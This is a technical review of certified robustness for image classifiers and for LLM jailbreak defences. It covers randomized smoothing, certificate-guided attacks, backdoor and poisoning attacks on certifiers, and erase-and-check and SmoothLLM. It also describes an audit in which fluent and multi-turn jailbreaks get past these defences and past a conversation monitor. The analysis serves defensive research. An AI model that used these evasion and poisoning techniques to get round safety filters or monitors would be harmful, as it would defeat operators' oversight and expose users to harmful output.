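Cullen and colleagues argue in *Position* that researchers misdescribe what a certificate measures. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of class, which for an adversarial input may be a change back to the correct class. Papers usually present the radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which suggests that the input itself is unaltered and correctly classified.

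An extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75. Smoothing certifies every input with a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.67σ, and each certificate is true.

This argument applies only partly to certified accuracy, because researchers compute it on unaltered test inputs whose labels they know. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 10%, which shows that it is useless. The Shadow Attack doesn't contradict certified accuracy. If a model has 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, an attacker who stays within 0.5 of each test image can't push its accuracy below 49%, apart from sampling error. Cullen and colleagues concede that the usual description is right when the true class is known, as most papers assume it is.

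A deployed system has neither the label nor the original image, x. It receives an input x′ that someone may have altered, and can compute a certificate only for x′. If the attacker could have moved the image by at most ε, and the certified radius at x′ is at least ε, then x lies inside the certified ball and the model would have given it the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. If the attacker could have moved the image further than the certified radius, as in the Shadow Attack, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the model would have given x the same answer.

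A certificate does protect against an attacker who has to stay within the radius, so Cullen and colleagues go too far when they write that it provides no inherent security. But their complaint about wording is fair. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) says that a certificate computed at run time can guarantee that an attacker did not manipulate the input. No certificate can guarantee this, even when the attacker's changes are small, because it cannot detect a change that leaves the answer the same.

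Ordinary adversarial examples tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so a large radius might suggest that tampering is less likely. Cullen and colleagues describe this inference as a heuristic with no theory behind it. It would have misled users in the Shadow Attack tests on CIFAR-10, where the altered images had larger radii than the natural ones at every noise level.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about other protections. They call for studies of users' expectations to test this prediction.

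### Using certificates to find smaller changes

Certificates can also help an attacker search for adversarial examples. A certificate rules them out inside its ball, so the attacker can skip the points there. The Certification Aware Attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) moves in the direction that most reduces the gap between the two leading classes, in steps slightly longer than the current certified radius. It also records the certified balls from earlier steps and jumps past all of them.

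Once the answer changes, the attack uses certificates for the wrong class to shrink the alteration. Every point within the certified radius also gets the wrong answer, so the attack can move back towards the original image by slightly less than that radius and still succeed. Suppose the boundary is flat, which makes smoothing certificates exact apart from sampling error, and lies at distance 1 from the original image. If steps are 5% longer than the certified radius, the first step reaches distance 1.05. The certified radius there is 0.05, and moving back by 95% of it ends at 1.0025, almost the smallest change possible.

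The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers. The sizes are median l2 distances over successful attacks only.

| Dataset | σ | Success, guided | Success, PGD | Size, guided | Size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
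| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guided attack succeeded about as often as PGD and found changes 7% to 15% smaller. It was also faster in every test, taking 0.53 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, compared with 2.17 for PGD. The sizes of the changes on ImageNet are harder to compare because the guided attack failed on many more images. If these were the difficult ones, leaving them out lowers its median change size.

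All these adversarial examples lie outside the certified radii. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the median change was 56% larger than the radius. The true distance to the nearest change of class lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful attack, so developers can use the attack to estimate how much larger the certificates could be.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep certificates secret. For smoothing, they should also withhold the class probabilities, because an attacker who knows σ can compute the radius from them. Even a rough estimate of σ can be enough, since in some tests the attack still found smaller changes when its estimate was 50% too high.

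Keeping certificates secret makes no difference under the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows every weight and can compute the certificates directly. Secrecy could slow down an attacker who can only send queries, but Cullen and colleagues leave testing this to future work. They ran every attack on certified models without comparing them with undefended ones, so their experiments do not show that certifying a model makes it less secure overall.

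### Forcing a system to abstain

A system that certifies each input as it arrives needs a fallback, such as a human reviewer, for inputs it can't certify. Lorenz and colleagues point out that an attacker can overload the fallback without ever causing a wrong answer. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

By one estimate, a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an image. If the share of images sent to a person rises from 5% to 95%, the average time per image rises from the equivalent of 51 model runs to 951. The same kind of delay could affect an app store that scans submissions for malware with a certified classifier and sends the uncertain ones to human reviewers. An attacker who puts a trigger into a popular software library could hold up new apps and updates across the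 store.

To force abstention, an attacker who controls the training plants a backdoor. On images, the trigger is a white square, four pixels wide, in the top left corner. The attacker adds a term to the loss that applies only to images with the trigger. This term pushes the upper bound of some wrong class's score above the lower bound of the correct class's score, so the certifier can't prove that the correct class wins.

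On MNIST, with an l∞ limit of 0.05, the altered network certified 94% of normal images and none of those with the trigger. It still classified 98.6% of the images with the trigger correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

An attacker who can only contribute training data adds images that carry the trigger and have random labels. The network cannot learn a consistent answer for the trigger, so its margins shrink. When such images made up 1% of the training data, with a limit of 0.02, the share of images with the trigger that were certified fell from 92% to 16% for adversarially trained networks, while the share for normal images hardly changed. The paper's abstract links 1% poisoned data to drops of up to 95 percentage points, but that figure comes from the attack with full control of training.

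The attacker wanted the network to abstain on images with the trigger, but training for provable robustness prevented this at larger limits. At a limit of 0.05, the network still certified 94% of these images. This didn't make it safe, because certified robustness here counts stable answers even when they are wrong, and the attack produced certified wrong answers. Accuracy on images with the trigger averaged only 8.8% across the networks trained for five different limits.

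Existing backdoor defences did little. In one test, removing the least active neurons raised the certified share of images with the trigger from 16% to 38%, compared with 91% for normal images. Two detection methods found nothing, because they look for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one class. Lorenz and colleagues recommend a fallback that can handle the system's full load, and suggest that researchers try to prove a limit on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

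### Poisoning that shrinks the certified radius

The backdoor of Lorenz and colleagues stays hidden until someone adds the trigger. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that instead weakens the model on a whole class of normal inputs. The attacker makes barely visible changes to training images of that class and leaves the labels correct, so the poisoning is hard to spot by inspecting the data.

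The attack chooses its changes by solving two nested optimization problems. The inner problem is to train a network on the altered data with a method designed for smoothing. The outer problem is to adjust the data to reduce the trained network's average certified radius on the target class. Each pixel may change by at most 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST.

For ships in CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the average certified radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06. Part of this drop came from accuracy on ships falling from 86% to 27%, because the average counts misclassified images as having a radius of zero. Among correctly classified ships, the average radius fell from about 0.61 to 0.22. The overall average fell less with more elaborate training methods. It fell from 0.59 to 0.38 with MACER, which directly maximises the certified radius, and from 0.50 to 0.27 with SmoothAdv, which trains on attacks against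 the smoothed classifier.

The certificates were still correct, and the radii shrank because the poisoned data had moved the decision boundary closer to the ships. Mehra and colleagues found that PGD needed an average l2 change of 1.75 to fool the classifier trained on clean ship images, but only 0.13 after poisoning. A developer with clean, labelled test images could notice the damage by certifying each class separately. On CIFAR-10, the fall in accuracy would reveal it even sooner. On the digit 8 in MNIST with σ = 0.5, accuracy fell only from 99% to 91% while the average radius halved, so the radius would be the clearer warning.

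One defense against poisoning is to certify the training process as well. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that researchers can treat training plus a single prediction as one function of the training data and apply randomized smoothing to it. The resulting certificate guarantees that the prediction would have stayed the same if an attacker had changed a limited amount of the training data. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes gaps in early versions of this approach. One covered changes to labels but not to images, so it would not cover the attack of Mehra and colleagues, and another gave loose radii for backdoors.

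### Certificates for other kinds of change

A certificate in one norm gives some protection in another, but often very little. Cullen and colleagues state in *Position* that an l2 radius of r guarantees an l∞ radius of r/√d for an input with d coordinates. An l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore covers changes of up to 0.009 to every coordinate, or about two steps on the 8-bit scale. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers a third of a step, which is less than the smallest change an attacker could make to every pixel. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* cites proofs that, whatever noise is used, the largest l∞ radius smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d unless the method uses more information than the network's labels on noisy inputs.

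Other methods directly certify robustness to a particular change, such as rotation. Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so a verifier can divide a range of angles into short intervals, bound every pixel's value over each interval, and then propagate those bounds through the network as usual. Mohapatra et al. (2020) verified networks against a wider family of such changes.

Levine and Feizi developed a defence against patches, such as stickers on road signs, in which a majority vote provides the certificate. Suppose a network separately classifies 32 vertical strips of a CIFAR-10 image. Each strip is four pixels wide and starts at a different column, and strips that reach the right edge continue from the left. A patch five pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, it moves eight votes from the winning class to a rival, reducing the lead by 16. If the winner leads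 by more than 16 votes, no patch of this width can change the answer, whatever it shows and wherever it is.

A certificate against one patch does not cover a second patch, and a certificate against rotation does not cover the shading used in the Shadow Attack. Cullen and colleagues therefore want researchers to certify against as wide a range of attacks as possible, since an attacker needs only one kind that was left out. They acknowledge that running several certifiers on each input takes more computation. Text has no counterpart to the distance between pixel values, so Huang et al. (2023) certified sequence classifiers against a limited number of edits.

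## Certificates for language model defences

Small changes to an image rarely alter what it shows, so limiting the change to each pixel is a reasonable starting point for a certificate. In text, adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

Attackers also have less reason to keep their changes small. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model comply anyway. The attacker usually writes the whole prompt and has nobody to hide the changes from. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the added text can be obvious to any reader and longer than the request itself.

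Existing guarantees therefore depend on counts of particular kinds of edit. The guarantee for erase-and-check, the defence of Kumar and colleagues, holds only if an attacker adds no more than a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how many characters of an added suffix have to change before the attack stops working. Both guarantees apply only to harmful requests, so they don't ensure that answers to ordinary prompts stay the same.

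### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check relies on a safety filter, a program that labels a text harmful or safe. Suppose the attacker may add up to d tokens at the end of a request. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt with its last token removed, its last two removed, and so on up to its last d. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

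If an attacker appends six tokens to a request and d is at least six, one of the texts that the filter checks is the original request. If the filter labels that request harmful, the defence rejects the altered prompt. This proof holds for any filter and any six tokens.

The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 requests when they instructed Llama 2, a general language model, to act as the filter. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised all 120 harmful requests in its test set. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as low as 97.5%, at 95% confidence. The training and test requests came from the same dataset, so accuracy on other harmful requests could be lower.

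The erasing step adds protection. Without it, an automated attack reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens. If d, the maximum number of tokens erased, is at least 12, erase-and-check is certain to reject every such prompt, provided the filter recognises the original request as harmful.

A larger d means more texts to check, and the defence rejects a safe prompt if the filter wrongly flags any of them. At d = 20, it accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. These prompts were questions about subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie, and were easy to tell apart from harmful requests. Safe prompts about sensitive subjects would probably cause more false alarms.

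Kumar and colleagues also considered a majority vote over the same texts, and proved that it could not certify suffixes longer than d/2 tokens. With a longer suffix, most of the texts still contain part of it, and the filter might label all of those texts safe. Attackers gain little from making a safe prompt look harmful, so the guarantee only has to cover harmful prompts, and erase-and-check can provide that without a vote.

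Other versions cover tokens added elsewhere in the prompt, but they need many more checks. If the attacker may scatter tokens throughout the request, the defence has to check the prompt with every possible subset of up to d tokens erased. A 14-token request with 20 scattered tokens has 34 tokens, and there are about 15 billion ways to erase up to 20 of them. In tests with DistilBERT, erasing up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

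All versions assume that the attacker leaves the words of the original request unchanged and in order. Kumar and colleagues do not cover attacks that alter the request, leaving these to future work.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption about suffixes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. The program makes N copies of a prompt and replaces a share q of the characters in each copy at random. Other versions insert characters or replace a consecutive block. The language model answers every copy, and a judge, usually another program, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken answers. Otherwise, it returns one of the others, so a tie counts as a successful defence.

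The method exploits a weakness of suffixes found by automated search, which often stop working when a few characters change. The theorem turns this observation into an assumption. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and succeeds whenever fewer do. Let p be the probability that the random replacements change at least k characters of the suffix. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies fail to jailbreak the model, which has probability

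Σ C(N, t) · pᵗ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every whole number t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

In tests by Robey and colleagues on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. With q = 10%, the program replaces 16 characters. If k is 8, then p is 0.79, and ten copies give a 99.3% chance of success. If k is 12, p falls to 0.10 and the chance of success to 0.1%.

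The guarantee therefore depends heavily on k, which SmoothLLM does not measure for the prompts it receives. Smoothing for images estimates p from the actual input, but SmoothLLM's theorem calculates p from an assumed value of k. The true value depends on the suffix, which the attacker chooses.

The published formula for p also contains a counting error. To find the probability that i of the M replaced characters fall in the suffix, it uses the number of ways to choose i characters from M instead of from the suffix. If a three-character prompt ends in a one-character suffix and the program replaces two characters, the chance of hitting the suffix is 2/3, but the formula gives 4/3. In the 168-character example with k = 8, it gives less than 0.002% instead of 79%. Robey and colleagues probably used the correct count in their calculations, because their plots show high success rates for similar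 settings.

Correcting this count still leaves a gap in the proof. The definition of k covers only changes to the suffix, but SmoothLLM also replaces characters in the request. The proof assumes that these replacements don't affect whether the attack works.

### How many votes a certificate needs

An operator could instead estimate p from the votes. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, calculated the smallest number of copies that could show that p is above one half. If all N copies get the same verdict, the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval for p is

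0.025^(1/N).

When all copies agree, the lower limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.478 for five copies and 0.541 for six, so it takes at least six copies to exceed one half. A certificate needs only a lower limit, and a one-sided limit at the same 5% level would exceed one half with five copies. With ten copies, the two-sided limit stays above one half if one copy disagrees (0.555) but not if two do (0.444).

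Pratap and colleagues describe this calculation as part of the guarantees for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, but neither theorem uses it. SmoothLLM's theorem derives p from k, and erase-and-check doesn't use a vote. The limit also applies only to the prompt the system received. It indicates how a vote over many more copies of that prompt would turn out, but certifying other prompts would require another theorem.

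### Attacks that survive k changes

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really fail once k characters have changed. They used Llama 2 and Vicuna, two language models with about seven billion parameters each, and measured how often attacks succeeded after different numbers of changes. The success rate fell roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero. For Llama 2 and GCG, an automated attack that appends a suffix, the fitted curve was

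0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The gradual fall does not by itself contradict the assumption, because k can differ between suffixes. The remaining 1.3% is better evidence against the assumption, although judge errors may account for part of it. Robey and colleagues found that some judges classify an answer as a jailbreak when its only content is a complaint that the prompt makes no sense.

The assumption fits worse for PAIR, an attack that produces fluent prompts whose effect depends on their meaning. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher. In Robey and colleagues' own tests on Vicuna, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 82% to 47%. On GPT-4, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 50% to 25%.

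Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker assumption, called (k, ε)-unstable. Under this assumption, the attack may still succeed after at least k characters of the suffix have changed, but with probability at most ε. The probability p is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance that at least k suffix characters change, and the formula for the vote stays the same. Their definition covers the whole altered prompt, so it also accounts for changes to the request.

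In the paper's worked example, an operator accepts ε = 5%, and the fitted curve falls below this at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, p is at least about 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies to reach a 95% chance of success, but by its own formula two would be enough, because the defence then fails only if both copies jailbreak the model. No value of k on this curve gives an ε below 1.3%.

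The new formula corrects SmoothLLM's counting error but introduces a smaller one. SmoothLLM draws each replacement from 100 characters, so each has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the character unchanged. The new formula counts these replacements as changes, which makes its lower bound on p slightly too high. In the earlier example with k = 8 and ε = 0, it gives 0.81 instead of 0.79.

A more serious limitation is that ε is estimated from tests of existing attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume a non-adaptive attacker, who cannot see the random replacements or adjust the suffix in response. But an attacker could search in advance for a suffix that survives random replacements, and the true ε for that suffix could be much higher than the measured one. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, using a substitute for SmoothLLM that allows gradient-based search, and found it no stronger than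 the ordinary attack. That result is encouraging but does not put a bound on ε. The new certificate is therefore closer to a forecast for a known type of attack than to a guarantee against every suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that operators would have to refit the curve for each model and attack.

### Adversarial text without a fixed location

Both original guarantees assume that the adversarial text is separate from the request. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences that inspect or alter prompts, using jailbreaks in which the two are hard to separate. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources. These were fluent texts whose overall meaning carried the attack, so a defence could not stop it by removing a short passage. The team wrote down how each defence should fail if its assumption did not hold, then tested it on six open-weight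 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The tests produced 13,800 records. An automated judge labelled the answers, and three people checked a sample.

The table gives the percentage of single-message attacks that succeeded. The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 52 |
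| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 11.5 |

Neither SmoothLLM nor erase-and-check made much difference on average. For SmoothLLM, Pratap and colleagues explain that the whole prompt acts as the suffix. If the attack survives changes to more than a tenth of its characters, a program that replaces a tenth of them can never change the k characters needed to stop it. The theorem's p is then 0, so the theorem guarantees no protection. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one replacement rate for SmoothLLM and did not measure k for their prompts.

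Erase-and-check was tested by removing the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, up to about 198 tokens on average. The success rate was 13.16% at all three depths, and all the erased versions of a prompt got the same label. This would be expected if the harmful meaning runs through the whole text and no deletion from the end isolates a plain harmful request.

Some results suggest that the audit's erase-and-check differs from the published one. In 283 records, every erased version was unsafe, yet 91 of these attacks succeeded. Kumar and colleagues' rule would have rejected the prompt after a single harmful label from the filter.

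The increases in the table also call for caution. Pratap and colleagues attribute Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% to SmoothLLM, and suggest that random characters weakened the model's tendency to refuse. The difference has a p-value of about 0.03 before correction for the 30 combinations of model and defence that they compared. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter, as published, can only block prompts, so they cannot make a model comply more often. Yet DeepSeek-r1 went from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. Variation between runs or details of the audit's setup must have caused these two increases, and could also have contributed to Phi-4's.

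Erase-and-check's theorem is true, but it does not apply to the audit's prompts. A counterexample would be a request that the filter labels harmful, followed by at most d added tokens that make the defence accept it, and none of the audit's prompts has this form. SmoothLLM's theorem is false as printed because of the counting error. The corrected version, restricted to changes in the suffix, is true, but real attacks rarely meet its condition exactly.

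Pratap and colleagues found a similar problem with a monitor that reads a conversation after each message and can stop it. They gave the monitor a statistical stopping rule that provably detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the harmfulness scores tend to rise once an attack begins. When attackers spread a request over four messages, each message looked harmless and the scores hardly rose. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of these and in 15% of the others. DeepSeek-r1, which had refused every single-message attack without a defence, complied with 75.7% of the attacks spread over several messages.

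## How certified and empirical robustness figures compare and how long each has lasted

Researchers can measure an image classifier's robustness by proof and by attack on the same test images. Suppose they test a model on 1,000 images at one norm and radius. A sound verifier certifies the correct answer for 450 images, and the strongest available attack fails on 600. The 600 must include the 450, because no attack within the certified radius can succeed. The model is not robust on the other 400, which it gets wrong either before or after the attack alters them. The 150 images that withstood the attack but were not certified remain undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

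If a better attack breaks 100 of the undecided images, the range shrinks to 45–50%. If a better verifier instead certifies 100 of them, the range becomes 55–60%. The model is the same in both cases, so a higher certified accuracy can come from a more robust model or from a better proof about an existing one.

This range applies to a single model. The highest certified accuracy and the highest empirical robust accuracy in the literature come from different models, so the gap between them does not measure how uncertain either figure is.

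### Current figures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers most often compare defences on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ limit of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. In April 2026, its top entry was a network from 2024, trained with 300 million generated images. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attack.

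The certified figures are much lower than the empirical ones. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the leading methods for producing certifiable networks under equal conditions. Their best network had a certified accuracy of 35.41% and classified 54.28% of unaltered images correctly. The best earlier certified accuracy they list is 35.44%. They used only one convolutional architecture, so a more specialised design may do better.

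Most large-scale certificates in the l2 norm come from randomized smoothing. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods for smoothed classifiers. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at the best noise level σ for each radius. "Noise only" is the original method, which trains on images with random noise.

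| l2 radius | CIFAR-10, noise only | CIFAR-10, best | ImageNet, noise only | ImageNet, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| 1.0 | 23.8 | 38.9 | 37.2 | 44.0 |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 27.0 |

These may not be the current records, because the comparison leaves out some methods, including that of Carlini et al. (2023). An early version of RobustBench, with entries up to November 2020, lists a best accuracy of 80.53% under attack on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5, or 74.50% without extra training data. Both figures predate the training on generated images that later raised the l∞ results, so the current record is probably higher.

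ImageNet has no directly comparable certified and empirical figures. Its usual attack benchmark uses an l∞ limit of 4/255, and the best networks of 2024 kept about 60% accuracy at that limit. If every pixel may change, a smoothing certificate with an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to l∞ changes of about a twelfth of that limit.

Certified methods can at least be compared with one another there. At an l2 radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.08% certified accuracy for smoothing, which needed 2,000 network runs per image, and cite 35.0% for a 2023 Lipschitz network, which needed one. LipNeXt has since reached 41.2% at this radius. At radius 1, Hu and colleagues report gains of up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

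### Training a network to be provable

A network needs special training before a verifier can certify much about it. Adversarial training reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error, only at points that an attack finds. These may not be the worst points in the ball, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training usually reduces an upper bound instead.

The basic method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes intervals through the layers during training and adjusts the weights to reduce the highest loss the intervals allow. The network learns weights for which the intervals are fairly accurate, but this restricts what else it can learn.

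Newer methods relax the restriction by combining intervals with attacks. SABR runs an attack first, then computes intervals for a small box around the point it finds. TAPS uses intervals for the early layers and an attack for the later ones. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. None of these losses is an upper limit on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still sound because a separate verifier computes them after training.

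The table shows results from Mao and colleagues as percentages. The first three columns of figures describe the network with the highest certified accuracy in each setting. The last column gives the best result under attack for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and l∞ limit | Certified | Same network, attacked | Undecided | Adversarially trained, attacked |
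|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.52 | 98.58 | 0.06 | 98.97 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.95 | 94.66 | 0.71 | 95.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 3.28 | 72.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.41 | 36.02 | 0.61 | 42.48 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.73 | 28.49 | 0.76 | 33.16 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, only 61 of the 10,000 test images (0.61%) are undecided for this network, so better proofs could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.61 points. The certified record of 35.41% is 38.3 points below the empirical record of 73.71%, and nearly all of that gap comes from differences between the two networks.

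Some of the difference comes from the training method, and how much depends on which adversarial method is used for comparison. With the same architecture, an adversarial training method called EDAC reached 42.48% accuracy under attack, 6.5 points more than the certified network. The simpler, standard method of training on PGD attacks reached 35.93%, slightly less than the certified network.

The leader on RobustBench is another 31.2 points above the EDAC network. The best entry that uses neither extra nor generated data reaches 58.09%, about halfway between them. Larger networks and better training methods probably explain much of the gap between the EDAC network and that entry, and extra data and computation probably explain much of the rest, though the networks differ in several ways at once. The difference in network size is itself partly due to the need for provability, because branch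 and bound becomes too slow on very large networks.

More data also helps certified networks. Brau and colleagues report that generated images raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks by up to 8%, and that doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about 5%. They doubt that these gains can continue indefinitely. Adversarial training has a similar problem. The current leader took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and its developers project that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰.

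Requiring provable robustness lowers accuracy more on unaltered images. At 8/255, the best certified network classified 54.28% of them correctly, compared with 78.95% for the EDAC network and 91.27% for one trained without a defence. A network cannot be robustly correct on an image it gets wrong unaltered, so even a perfect verifier could not raise this network's certified accuracy above 54.28%. The loss almost disappears on MNIST with a limit of 0.1, where MTL-IBP reached 99.18% and ordinary training reached 99.50%.

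Relaxing the training can raise a network's certified accuracy while making the network harder to verify. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP certified 55.99% of images and left only 0.11% undecided, while MTL-IBP certified 64.41% and left 3.28% undecided. A stronger verifier might therefore raise the MTL-IBP certified figure by a few points but could hardly change the IBP one.

Some images seem difficult for every certified training method. Mao and colleagues compared six networks trained on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and found 452 of the 10,000 test images that none of the six could certify, so combining the networks would not help with those images. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images.

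### Loose bounds and weak attacks

Proofs and attacks both work unusually well on networks with certified training, so the small undecided shares above do not show that attacks are equally thorough on other networks. Certified training leaves fewer neurons whose inputs can change sign within the ball. On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the EDAC network. With fewer such neurons, the verifier has fewer cases to split, and the loss varies more smoothly, which makes adversarial examples easier to find.

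Adversarially trained networks have almost no robustness proofs to compare with the attack results. Mao and colleagues tried to verify the first ten test images for each such network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none. The EDAC network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could in principle be far below the 42.48% measured by attacks.

Indirect evidence suggests that true robust accuracy is not far below the AutoAttack figure. On RobustBench, eleven adversarially trained networks without unusual components have a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack result, by at most 0.13 percentage points. The networks' own developers found most of these lower figures by running an additional attack. If AutoAttack regularly missed many adversarial examples on such networks, other attacks would probably have found more of them by now.

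The range of possible robust accuracy is wider for smoothed classifiers. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 classifier at an l2 radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 59.3% and classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly. Leaving an image unchanged is the weakest possible attack, so 76.6% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the classifier's robustness on up to 17.3% of images is unknown until someone runs a real attack. Tests by Cullen and colleagues showed that such attacks do find adversarial examples not far outside the certified radii.

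Loose bounds could therefore explain the whole difference between 59.3% and the 74.50% that an adversarially trained network reached without extra data, but not the whole difference between 59.3% and 80.53%, because 80.53% is higher than the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

One source of looseness is a simplification in the usual formula. The radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) treats all votes against the winning class as votes for a single rival. If p₁ is the winner's probability and p₂ the runner-up's, the full theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives

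R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simplified radius is never larger than the full one. If the winning class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the simplified formula gives 0.25σ and the full one 0.77σ. If the winner has only 45% and the runner-up still has 10%, the simplified formula certifies nothing, while the full one gives 0.58σ. These radii assume exact probabilities, and estimating the probabilities by sampling makes the radii smaller. Researchers often prefer the simplified version because it makes the confidence level easier to control.

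Even the full formula is loose for most networks, because it too has to allow for the worst possible one.

### Empirical figures after stronger attacks

Many published figures for accuracy under attack did not last long. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which give attacks a misleading or useless direction to search in but leave the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of these defences completely and one partly.

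Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, but these tests often missed weaknesses. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen more defences whose developers had attempted such tests.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack the same year so that researchers could test any defence without tuning an attack by hand. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case they found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for the *RobustBench* leaderboard and asked outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks as well.

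Some defences had almost no robustness left. Four methods published in 2019 and 2020 each classify about 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 79.28% to 18.50%, and a longer attack reduced it to 7.40%. An adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

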